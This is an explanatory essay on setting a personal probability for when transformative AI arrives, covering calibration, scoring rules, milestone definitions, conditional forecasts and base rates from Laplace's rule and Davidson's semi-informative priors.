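# Setting a personal probability for when transformative AI arrives, and weighing it against models and surveys

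## What a probability for transformative AI means and how it can be judged

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Governments, companies and individuals make plans that depend on whether and when it arrives. Many of them give a probability that it will arrive by a certain date, such as "40% before 2040". TAI can arrive only once, so they have no earlier arrivals to check the number against. They have to base it on definitions, historical comparisons, models and other people's forecasts.

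Those forecasts lay far apart in 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The survey defined AGI roughly as AI that outperforms strong professionals at almost all non-physical work. Six months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gave a 35–65% probability that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

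Someone who needs a single probability for TAI before 2040 cannot adopt both views. Averaging them is no better so far, because the two groups forecast different events, at different times and by different methods. It helps to know first what such a probability means and what could show that it was a good one.

### Credence

A credence is a person's degree of belief that something is true, stated as a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the example "I'm 70% sure I switched off the gas". The gas is either on or off, so the 70% describes the speaker's information. Similarly, a 40% probability that transformative AI arrives before 2040 describes a person's judgment of the evidence at the end of 2026.

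One way to give the number content is to imagine a choice between two tickets for the same prize. One pays if TAI arrives before 2040, the other if a blind draw from an urn of 100 balls, 40 of them red, comes up red. A person whose credence is 40% does not mind which ticket they get. (The prize has to be equally valuable either way, which money might not be after TAI.)

Two people with different information can hold different credences without either making a mistake. Philosophers disagree about whether two people with the same information can rationally do so. Defenders of the Uniqueness Thesis hold that a body of evidence supports exactly one rational response, and permissivists deny this. If the thesis is true, two forecasters who share all their evidence and still disagree cannot both be reasoning correctly.

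### The whole curve

Anyone with a credence about 2040 presumably also has one about 2030 and one about 2100. Together these make up a cumulative distribution, which gives for each year the probability that TAI has arrived by the end of it. The curve can rise or stay flat but never fall, and it levels off below 100% for a person who thinks TAI may never come. Here is an invented one:

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Average per year | Chance of arrival by the end of the period |
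|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 6% | 2% | 6% |
| 2030–2034 | 20% | 4% | 26% |
| 2035–2039 | 14% | 2.8% | 40% |
| 2040–2049 | 20% | 2% | 60% |
| 2050–2099 | 25% | 0.5% | 85% |
| 2100 or later, or never | 15% | – | – |

The mode is the most likely arrival date, which here is the early 2030s. The median is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, which is the end of 2044 if the probability for the 2040s is spread evenly across the decade. The tail is the long stretch of low yearly probability on the right of the curve, and 40% of the total probability lies beyond 2049. There is no mean date because the forecast includes some chance that TAI never arrives, and "never" can't be averaged with dates. Someone with this forecast can correctly say that the early 2030s are the most likely time for TAI and that it will probably not arrive before 2040.

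Published forecasts have the same lopsided shape. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) describes the probability curve that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project then held for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave a 27% chance of arrival by that point. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. By US presidential term, he gave 28% to the current one, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. On these numbers, a planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one. Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates.

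In January 2026, the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had confused these summary figures, comparing the group's old modal year with a new figure based on medians and reporting the gap as a change of mind. The forecast had changed, but the change is smaller when medians are compared with medians. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030.

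### Why one event cannot show calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so that 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it a joint property of the forecasts and the events, so it can't be judged from the forecasts alone. To measure it, an evaluator sorts many resolved forecasts into bins by probability. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), a test of AI forecasters on past events, uses ten bins of equal width and compares the average probability in each with the share of questions that resolved Yes.

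A calibration check groups forecasts by probability and compares that probability with the share of events in the group that happened. The forecast for TAI before 2040 is in a group of one, so in 2040 that share will be either 0% or 100%. A forecast of 40% can't match either result. Only a forecast of complete certainty could, and calibration checks aren't meant to reward certainty.

US presidential elections show how many events it can take to tell a skilled forecaster from a guesser. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) imagined a forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time competing with a pundit who tosses a coin. The forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time needs 559 elections. Forecasts of when transformative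 AI arrives are even harder to judge this way because, unlike an election, its arrival doesn't recur.

Might a person make up for this by stating more numbers about the same event? Grimmer and colleagues dealt with a version of that idea, since each election also produces some fifty state results. Suppose a forecaster predicts N outcomes in each of T elections, with error variance σ² and a correlation ρ between errors within one election. The variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is then

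σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T.

Adding more states shrinks the left-hand term but not the other. For TAI, T is 1. A person can state a credence for every year from 2027 to 2100, but one arrival date settles all 74, so adding more years does not reduce the uncertainty σ²ρ.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast informative. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of a weather forecaster who always quotes the long-run average for the date. These forecasts are calibrated by construction but often give little information about the particular day. They lack sharpness, which is the concentration of probability on fewer outcomes.

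### Scoring a single forecast

A scoring rule grades each forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score, which Brier proposed in 1950, is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The logarithmic score, which goes back at least to Good in 1952, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its best value is 0, and it has no lower limit.

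Take two people, one at 10% for TAI before 2040 and the other at 60%:

| Forecast | Brier score if TAI arrives | Brier score if not | Log score if TAI arrives | Log score if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 |

The two rules agree on who did better in each case, but they differ most when a forecast near 0% or 100% turns out wrong. If TAI arrives, someone who had said 0.1% gets a Brier score of 0.998, which is not much worse than the 0.81 for 10%, but a log score of −6.91. Someone who had said 0% gets a log score of minus infinity.

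The log scores also show how much a single outcome should change an observer's trust in the two forecasters. Suppose the observer trusted them equally beforehand. If TAI arrives, the observer should favour the 60% forecaster by six to one, because that forecaster gave the outcome six times the probability that the 10% forecaster did. If it does not arrive, the observer should favour the 10% forecaster by 2.25 to one (0.9 against 0.4). Either result is evidence about whom to trust, but a single outcome is far from enough to establish anyone's calibration.

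Both rules reward stating one's true belief, and the proof for the Brier score takes one line. Let q be the person's actual credence and p the number they report. The score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The reported probability p affects only the term (p − q)², which is zero when p equals the credence q and positive otherwise. With a credence of 40%, reporting 40% gives an expected score of 0.24, reporting 60% gives 0.28, and reporting 10% gives 0.33, where lower is better. The expected log score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q, where the expected score is highest.

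Gneiting and Raftery call rules with this property strictly proper, and some natural-looking rules lack it. Under absolute error, |p − o|, the person with a 40% credence expects a penalty of 0.4 + 0.2p, so they do best by reporting zero. Counting a forecast as right when it falls on the correct side of 50% is not strictly proper either, since 51% and 99% get the same score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) advises against ever using that method as the main measure for yes-or-no questions.

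The same paper points out that wrong or ambiguous resolutions stop a scoring rule from being strictly proper, a weakness that matters a good deal for TAI. Someone who expects the judges to announce TAI too readily gets the best expected score by reporting the probability of the announcement, which is higher than their credence in TAI itself.

### What can be judged before 2040

It may not be possible to score a forecast of TAI before 2040 for another thirteen years. Until then, the closest thing to a track record is accuracy on related questions that resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* evaluates forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters (people with top accuracy records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions) and subject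 experts did about equally well overall. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress more than the experts had.

Such comparisons are fair only when everyone answers the same questions. *Pitfalls* describes a set of 50 questions about coin tosses and 50 about rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who answers every rare-event question perfectly but does no better than chance on the coin tosses improves their average Brier score only from about 0.149 to 0.125. Another forecaster could get the same improvement by doing modestly better than chance on the coin tosses alone.

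A good forecasting record on related questions is also only limited evidence that someone's TAI forecast is sound. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. But Epoch AI also notes that a person can have long timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. They might, for instance, doubt that high scores lead to large economic effects, and accurate benchmark forecasts don't show whether that doubt is justified.

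Credences can be checked for consistency before the outcome is known. If TAI arrives before 2035, it also arrives before 2040, so a credence in the earlier date must not exceed the credence in the later one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this norm No Drop. Suppose someone gives 50% for before 2035 and 40% for before 2040. Their two Brier scores, where lower is better, add up to 0.61 if TAI arrives before 2035, 0.61 if it arrives from 2035 to 2039, and 0.41 if it arrives later or never. If they had given 45% for both, the totals would have been 0.605, 0.505 and 0.405, which are lower in every case. This is an instance of a general theorem that, under any continuous, strictly proper score, any set of credences that breaks the laws of probability scores worse in every possible case than some set that obeys them.

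*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) ran ten kinds of check on AI forecasters and found that the more consistent ones also tended to be more accurate, as measured by Brier scores. This is limited evidence, because the sample was small and the models are now outdated. Consistency is also a weak test, since a person can be perfectly consistent with a probability of 1% or 99%.

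A reader can still judge the reasons behind the number by checking whether the data are sound, whether the steps follow, and whether the forecaster has said what would change their mind. Grimmer and colleagues think such checks can rule out psychics and animals said to predict the future, but can't be used to choose between serious methods without results. This seems about right for TAI. Good reasons can narrow the range of defensible credences a lot, but the range will still include several quite different numbers.

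### Three kinds of forecast

A timelines model is an explicit calculation that turns stated inputs into a probability distribution over arrival dates. The model output is that distribution before anyone adjusts it. A judgment-based forecast is a probability that a person or group gives without using an explicit model. An all-things-considered forecast is what a person believes after weighing models, other people's views and whatever the models omit. The research institute Epoch AI separated model-based from judgment-based forecasts in a review of forecasts up to 2022, whose dates are now outdated, and treated the judgment-based ones as closer to an all-things-considered view.

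The probability a person states is not always the one they believe after weighing everything they consider relevant. One commenter on *Broad Timelines* said they usually state probabilities close to the view they would hold without deferring to anyone, so that forecasters do not end up copying each other in a circle. The result is a useful judgment, but it leaves out other people's views, which the commenter believes are relevant.

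A model builder's own forecast can be earlier or later than the model's output. In January 2026, Eli Lifland's all-things-considered median for full coding automation was about 1.5 years later than the output of the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland's median for AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks was about 1.5 years earlier than the model's, because Lifland thought the model left out ways AI would speed up its own progress. Of the two forecasts that opened the puzzle, the panel's 2050 is a median of judgments, while Lifland and colleagues list their models' results separately from their own beliefs.

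A person who wants an all-things-considered probability that TAI arrives before 2040 first has to define TAI and find a base rate, meaning how often comparable events have happened. They then consult timelines models and surveys, correct for what the models omit, and choose a rule for combining everything into one probability. After that, they can test the result, revise it as evidence arrives, and decide how precisely to report it.

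## Choose the event, the window and the conditions

Early in 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a 10% probability to near-full automation of AI research by the end of the year, 5% to AI that outperforms top human experts, and 2.5% to AI that could sustain itself without people. These are one person's estimates from the same time, yet the highest is four times the lowest. If three people had each published one of these numbers as the chance of "AGI by the end of 2026", readers could have thought they disagreed about the speed of progress.

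People do use "AGI" this loosely. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The commentator Dean Ball claimed that an existing model, Claude Opus 4.5, basically met that definition, but Cotra disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", which means AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

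Nobody can score a forecast that doesn't define its event. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, makes this criticism of the State of AI Report 2026, an annual review whose last prediction for the coming year is "AGI 2027". Its author graded the previous year's ten predictions as two right, five partly right and three wrong, but gave no definition by which to grade this one.

Definitions matter more as the event gets closer. In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra estimates that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. For example, "AI can do AI research" could mean that research would continue slowly if all the humans left, which Cotra expects within a couple of years. It could also mean that losing the AI would slow research more than losing the humans, which Cotra expects another couple of years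 later, or that research would go faster without humans, perhaps a year after that. Self-sufficient AI comes later still. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra said it was more likely than not within ten years.

### The main milestones

Most of the forecasts that someone working on TAI will come across use one of seven milestones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and its later updates define Automated Coder, Superhuman AI Researcher and Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The AGI definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the source of the 2050 median. PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). Large surveys of AI researchers usually use high-level machine intelligence.

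| Milestone | What AI must do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | All the coding at a leading AI company | The company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | All AI research and development | The company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI |
| AGI, as LEAP defines it | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Success on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
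| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, AI could automate 95% of US remote jobs |
| PASTA | Essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology | None stated |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Outperform humans, without help, at every possible task | None stated |
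| Transformative AI (TAI) | Change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | The size of the effect |

This order is only approximate, although a SAR can't come before an AC because it has to be able to do everything an AC does. LEAP requires less skill than TED-AI, but it also limits the cost, and its forecasters are predicting when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could come later than the technology itself. (A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes the milestone as beating "top human performance", a higher standard than the 90th percentile.) Karnofsky calls HLMI fairly similar to PASTA, although "every possible task" includes a lot of work that science doesn't need.

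TAI is defined by its effects, unlike the other milestones in the table, which are defined by abilities. Companies could have AI that meets every ability test in the table and still need years to build robots, win legal approval and reorganise work around it. TAI could also arrive before some of the milestones listed above it, if AI that falls short of them in a few areas can still transform the economy.

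Sorting forecasts by milestone can also show that a disagreement is real. LEAP's AGI requires less skill than TED-AI, so other things being equal it should arrive earlier. But the median expert on the panel said 2050, while Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance before 2028. The cost limit and slow recognition might explain a gap of a few years, and the November forecasters had six months of extra evidence. It is hard to see how these differences could explain two decades, so the two groups seem to disagree about how fast AI will improve.

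### Converting one milestone into another

To use a forecast of AGI as evidence about TAI, a forecaster needs two more numbers: the probability that AGI would prove transformative, and the lag between AGI and its transformative effects. Suppose someone gives 40% for AGI by the end of 2032, a 90% chance that AGI proves transformative, and a lag of three years. Then

P(TAI by 2035) = P(AGI by 2032) × P(TAI given AGI) = 0.40 × 0.90 = 36%.

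Converting an AGI forecast into a forecast for transformative AI requires moving the date later by the lag and multiplying the probability by the chance that AGI is transformative. Changing only the date would leave the probability at 40%, while changing only the probability would give 36% for 2032, which is three years too early.

Adding the lag to the median date for AGI doesn't give the median date for TAI. In this example, the probability of TAI reaches 50% three years after the probability of AGI reaches 55.6%, because 0.556 × 0.90 is 0.50. Someone whose AGI forecast levels off at 50% barely has a median date for AGI and has none for TAI.

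Using a single lag also hides uncertainty that can change the answer. Suppose the same person gives 40% for AGI by 2032 and 46% by 2034, and the lag is equally likely to be one, three or ten years. The median lag is still three years. For TAI to arrive by 2035, AGI must arrive by 2034 if the lag is one year, by 2032 if it is three, and by 2025 if it is ten. AGI did not arrive by 2025, so the three probabilities are 46%, 40% and 0%. Their average is 28.7%, and multiplying by 90% gives about 26% for TAI by 2035, ten points lower than with a single three-year lag.

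The lag may also depend on when AGI arrives. In the AI Futures Project's model, early automation of coding tends to be followed by fast progress, partly because some of the same inputs speed up both. Daniel Kokotajlo doubted this pattern because, if AGI comes late, companies will already have vast amounts of computing power, so progress from then on might be extremely fast. A person converting a whole curve should ask whether the same lag fits arrivals in 2028 and 2045.

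The calculation so far assumes that TAI comes only through AGI. To allow for other routes, the forecaster adds the probability that TAI arrives in time without AGI having led to it. LEAP's answers suggest that this could matter. Experts gave, on average, a 24% chance that AI's importance in 2040 would be comparable with that of agriculture and an 11% chance that it would be comparable with that of the rise of humans. If the Industrial Revolution belongs at the same level as agriculture, these add up to 35% for something like TAI. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, which multiply to about 20%. If TAI required AGI, it could not be more likely than AGI. Part of the gap may come from comparing averages with medians, but some panelists probably expect AI to have enormous effects without meeting LEAP's definition of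 AGI.

### How likely is AGI to be transformative?

Figures like the 90% in the example are common, but Ben Snodin, who worked out a personal timelines forecast in the early 2020s, put the chance that AGI would be transformative at 43%. Snodin first estimated the chance that it would not be, by multiplying three probabilities: 90% that AGI doesn't cause a global catastrophe, 70% that, if so, it doesn't cause an extraordinary rise in economic growth either, and 90% that, if it does neither, it doesn't change the world's course in some other unforeseen way. The product is about 57%, which leaves 43%.

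With Snodin's figure, a 40% probability of AGI by 2032 gives a 17% probability of TAI by 2035, instead of 36%. The probability of TAI by that route can't exceed 43%, however confident the forecaster is about AGI.

Most of Snodin's doubt was about growth. Snodin took an extraordinary rise to mean something like growth of more than 20% a year for a couple of decades, and gave this a 30% chance. Snodin argued that automating things is hard in practice, and had the impression from conversations with the economist Phil Trammell that a new technology very rarely produces growth that fast. Snodin admitted having no especially strong reasons for the exact figure.

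One commenter found the 57% very hard to believe and thought even 10% would be a stretch. The commenter argued that AGI would let factories produce intelligent labour. Chip companies have raised output by factors of millions over the decades. Robots are cheap compared with human workers once there is AI to direct them, and AI workers could improve the robots. Solar panels in sunny places take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, so energy need not stop the expansion soon. Physical things can also copy themselves quickly, since some bacteria double within 12 hours and a mouse population can grow more than 10,000-fold in a year. The commenter predicted that any detailed description of a world with AGI but without TAI would involve contradictions or very implausible requirements.

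Another commenter objected to using growth as the test. AI might first help someone win a war or take control of governments, and the economy might shrink while this happened. Such a change could be larger than the Industrial Revolution without showing up in growth figures for years.

Snodin replied that the two of them had different kinds of AGI in mind. Snodin had defined it as AI that does "a significant fraction of cognitive tasks" as well as any human and at no greater cost. The commenter seemed to mean something closer to a human mind, only better. Snodin would have given a significantly higher probability for that stronger version, though not necessarily 90%.

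The commenter's argument is persuasive for AI that can do essentially all work cheaply, including designing and running robots. It is weaker for LEAP's AGI, which need not do physical work and may cost five times as much as a person. Employers would have little reason to replace most workers with AI at that price, so much of the effect would come only after the price fell. Each milestone therefore needs its own conditional probability, and a figure of 90% for HLMI can't simply be reused for LEAP's AGI. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, reported significant disagreement among forecasters over whether automating AI research would transform the economy, and ran a pilot survey of eight forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to find out where they differed.

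### Conditions

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) makes its forecasts conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier forecasts were unclear about this because their supporting documents implied that they allowed for government action to slow AI down, while some of the forecasters explicitly assumed no such action. The November forecast, published in a post that urges companies to pause, also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

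Someone planning for what will actually happen needs an unconditional probability. If s is the chance of a deliberate slowdown, it is

(1 − s) × P(arrival given no slowdown) + s × P(arrival given a slowdown).

The middle of the range for TED-AI before 2028 is 50%, which is used here as the probability without a slowdown. If there is a 20% chance of a slowdown, and a 10% chance that TED-AI still arrives before 2028 if one happens, the overall probability is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

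For a later deadline the correction is usually smaller, because development has time to catch up after a pause of two or three years. If someone gives 60% for TAI before 2040 without a slowdown and 50% with one, the same 20% chance of a slowdown lowers the overall probability only to 58%.

This arithmetic goes wrong if governments are more likely to slow AI down when it is advancing quickly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the technology could produce TED-AI before 2028. Governments intervene in 40% of those cases, always in time to prevent it, and never intervene otherwise. The overall chance of a slowdown is still 20%, so multiplying 50% by 80% gives 40%. But TED-AI arrives in only 60% of the cases where it could, so the correct answer is 30%. The 80% should be multiplied by the chance of arrival in the cases where governments don't intervene, which is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. This is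 lower than the 50% chance if governments never intervened at all, because the interventions remove many of the fast cases.

### Mode, median and AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which AI automates AI research and then becomes superintelligent. The title gives the year Kokotajlo considered most likely, but his median had already moved to 2028 by publication, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported at the time. Eli Lifland's median was 2031.

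According to the AI Futures Project, the later figure that the Guardian and other newspapers compared with 2027 came from running the group's December 2025 model once, with every input set to its median. This can give a noticeably different date from the median of many runs with varied inputs. The articles also presented the figure as Kokotajlo's, but the website was showing results for Lifland's inputs. The newspapers were therefore comparing the mode of one forecaster's beliefs with a model output that was close to a median and used another forecaster's inputs.

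Comparing the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median makes the delay look like about three and a half years, taking a bare year to mean the middle of that year, as the group does. Comparing the old and new medians gives about two and a half years. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

A forecast date therefore needs a label giving the statistic, the milestone, the forecaster, and whether it is a belief or a model output. Asking for the probability of arrival by a fixed date removes the confusion over the statistic, but the label still needs the other three details.

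### The question for the running example

A forecasting question that can be settled later fits into one sentence: "As of [date], what is the probability that [milestone] happens by [last day of the window], as judged by [person, panel or measurement], assuming [conditions, or nothing]?"

The running example uses "before 2040", so the window closes at the end of 31 December 2039. Some people would take "by 2040" to include 2040 itself. TAI counts as having arrived once changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution are under way, even if they are unfinished. A system that could cause such changes but has not yet done so does not count. An imagined panel of economic historians decides whether TAI has arrived, because economic growth alone would miss some of the ways AI could transform the world. The probability takes into account possible pauses, wars and other interruptions.

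The question is then how likely it is, as of 31 December 2026, that by the end of 2039 AI will be changing the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The answer will be yes if most members of a panel of economic historians judge so in 2040. The probability covers futures with and without pauses or other interruptions.

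## Start from a base rate

A forecaster needs a starting probability before using evidence about current AI to update it. Suppose two forecasters agree that a new AI result is four times as likely to appear if TAI arrives before 2040 as if it doesn't. The one who started at 3% should move to 11%, and the one who started at 30% should move to 63%.

A base rate can supply that starting probability, but the most obvious one for TAI is useless. AI research began at a Dartmouth workshop in 1956 and had not produced TAI by the end of 2026, so its success rate over those 70 years is 0%. The same calculation in 1959, after only three years of research, would also have given 0% and made failure look just as certain.

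### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Laplace faced the same problem when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. For AI, we can treat each year as a trial with an unknown chance θ of producing TAI.

Laplace's rule starts by making every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − θ)ⁿ, so after n failures each value of θ gets a weight proportional to that. The chance of success in the next year is the average of θ under those weights:

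∫θ(1 − θ)ⁿ dθ ÷ ∫(1 − θ)ⁿ dθ = 1/(n + 2), where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

The result is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and taking the fraction of successes. After 70 failures, this is 1/72, or 1.4% for 2027. If TAI doesn't arrive in 2027 either, the chance for 2028 is 1/73, and so on. The chance of no TAI in the 13 years from 2027 to 2039 is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 83/84, which cancels to 71/84. That leaves a 15.5% chance of TAI before 2040.

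The rule starts with too high a probability. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that the rule would have given the people at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten. Counting months as trials instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, and people already knew this in 1956.

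### Setting the first-trial probability

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, generalises Laplace's rule by letting the forecaster choose p, the chance of success in the first year. Laplace's rule sets p at 1/2. Choosing p = 1/300 is equivalent to starting with an imaginary record of one success and 299 failures, and 70 real years without success then lower the yearly chance to 1/370.

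In general, the chance of success after n failures is 1/(1/p + n). The chance of failing k more times is again a product that cancels:

(1/p + n − 1)/(1/p + n) × … × (1/p + n + k − 2)/(1/p + n + k − 1) = (1/p + n − 1)/(1/p + n + k − 1).

Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of success within the next k years:

k / (1/p + n + k − 1).

With p = 1/300, n = 70 and k = 13, it is 13/382, or 3.4%. With p = 1/2 it is 13/84, the same 15.5% as before and more than four times as high. Here are some other values:

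| First-trial probability p | Chance of success in the first ten years | Chance before 2040, counting from 1956 | Chance before 2040, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 15.5% | 32.5% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 9.8% | 14.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 7.1% | 9.4% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The 70 years of failure lower an optimist's probability much more than a sceptic's. Counting from 1956, even a p close to 1 gives at most about 16% before 2040. With p = 1/1000, the failures only lower the probability from 1.3% to 1.2%. Davidson concluded that "we've been trying for ages" is a poor argument for a very low probability. Someone who gives 1% must have thought from the outset that the problem would probably take many centuries.

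The forecaster can also choose how firmly to hold the starting belief by changing the number of imaginary successes while keeping p fixed. Davidson preferred between half a success and one. For p = 1/300, half a success gives a 2.8% chance before 2040 and ten successes give 4.1%, so this choice matters much less than p.

### Which past cases are comparable?

To set p, a forecaster looks at a reference class, a group of past cases that seem comparable. Davidson used four reference classes and found none decisive.

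He gave most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Such fields have a good record, although people remember the successful ones best. On a cautious reading, AI research had a 25% chance of succeeding within its first century, so p = 1/300. On a more optimistic reading, it had a 50% chance within 50 years, so p is about 1/50.

Technologies that transform work and society as a whole are much rarer. If agriculture and the Industrial Revolution are the only two examples in about 10,000 years, the raw rate is one in 5,000 per year. But technology now advances far faster than it did for most of that time. Davidson allowed for this by making the chance in each year proportional to that year's technological progress, and from the same two events arrived at a ceiling for p of about 1/130, almost forty times the raw rate.

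A notable mathematical conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year. This class has better data than the others, but proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI. The last class was other transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. If ten such projects each had a 1% chance per year, we should expect about one success per decade, which seems too frequent.

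From all this Davidson settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle. (Epoch AI reports his first-trial probability as 4%, but that is the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from p = 1/300. A first-trial probability of 4% would give 12% before 2040.)

Someone who is unsure about p can spread their belief over several values, but they have to adjust the weights as years pass without TAI. If someone in 1956 thought 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 equally likely, the weights should be 7%, 36% and 57% by the end of 2026, because seventy years of failure are much less surprising if p is 1/1000 than if it is 1/10. The chance of TAI before 2040 is then 4.2%, instead of the 7.5% that equal weights would give. TAI might also be impossible. If a person with p = 1/300 gave that a 20% chance in 1956, their chance of TAI before 2040 is 2.6% instead of 3.4%.

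### When did the attempt begin, and what counts as a try?

Dartmouth is the usual starting point, but a forecaster might prefer 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the human brain first became affordable. Starting later changes the estimate little if p = 1/300, but raises it more if p is higher, because it excludes many of the failures that had lowered the estimate.

A sceptic could instead argue that people have tried to automate their work since civilisation began. Counting every year since 5000 BC reduces the chance before 2040 from 3.4% to 0.2%. But this gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year in the 2020s. When Davidson weighted early years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years. That makes the chance 2.2% to 2.5%.

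Years may also be the wrong thing to count, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. As an alternative, Davidson counted each 1% increase in total researcher-years as one trial. Each extra researcher-year then counts for less as the total grows, which allows for ideas becoming harder to find. The research workforce in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, while AI papers increased by about 11% a year in the two decades to 2019. At those rates, one year of AI research contains as many trials as two and a half years in a typical field. Multiplying both n and k by about 2.5 raises the chance before 2040 from 3.4% to 6.4%, if the 11% growth has continued and lasts until then.

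His third version counted each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system as a trial. It gave the highest results but relied on two guesses from 2020 about what the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost: $100 million or $100 billion. Companies passed the lower figure years ago. The growth in computing power since 2020 now counts as failed trials, so a forecaster using this version has to recalculate both past and future trials.

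Davidson defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. His central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4% using calendar years, 8% using researcher-years and 15% using computing power. He gave the three versions equal starting weight and assigned a 10% chance to AGI being impossible, which produced an overall estimate of 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. He calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

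The running example uses the calendar-year figure of 3.4%. This requires no forecast of the number of researchers or the amount of computing power, so growth in either can still count as evidence later. The figure is for AGI, and it would be somewhat lower for TAI because AGI's effects would take time to appear. But a finer adjustment would mean little, because p is uncertain by a factor of ten and Davidson admitted that his way of choosing it was not sensitive to small changes in the milestone.

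### Ignoring visible progress

Nothing in the formula depends on what AI can do. Davidson deliberately left out the achievements and methods of AI research, estimates of how much work remains, and the opinions of AI researchers. With the same p, two projects that have each run for 70 years both get a 3.4% chance of success in the next 13 years, even if one has nothing to show and the other is nearly finished. If success still hasn't come, the yearly chance falls from 1/370 in 2027 to 1/382 in 2039. For the nearly finished project it should rise, just as a bridge with one span left to build becomes more likely to open with each year of work.

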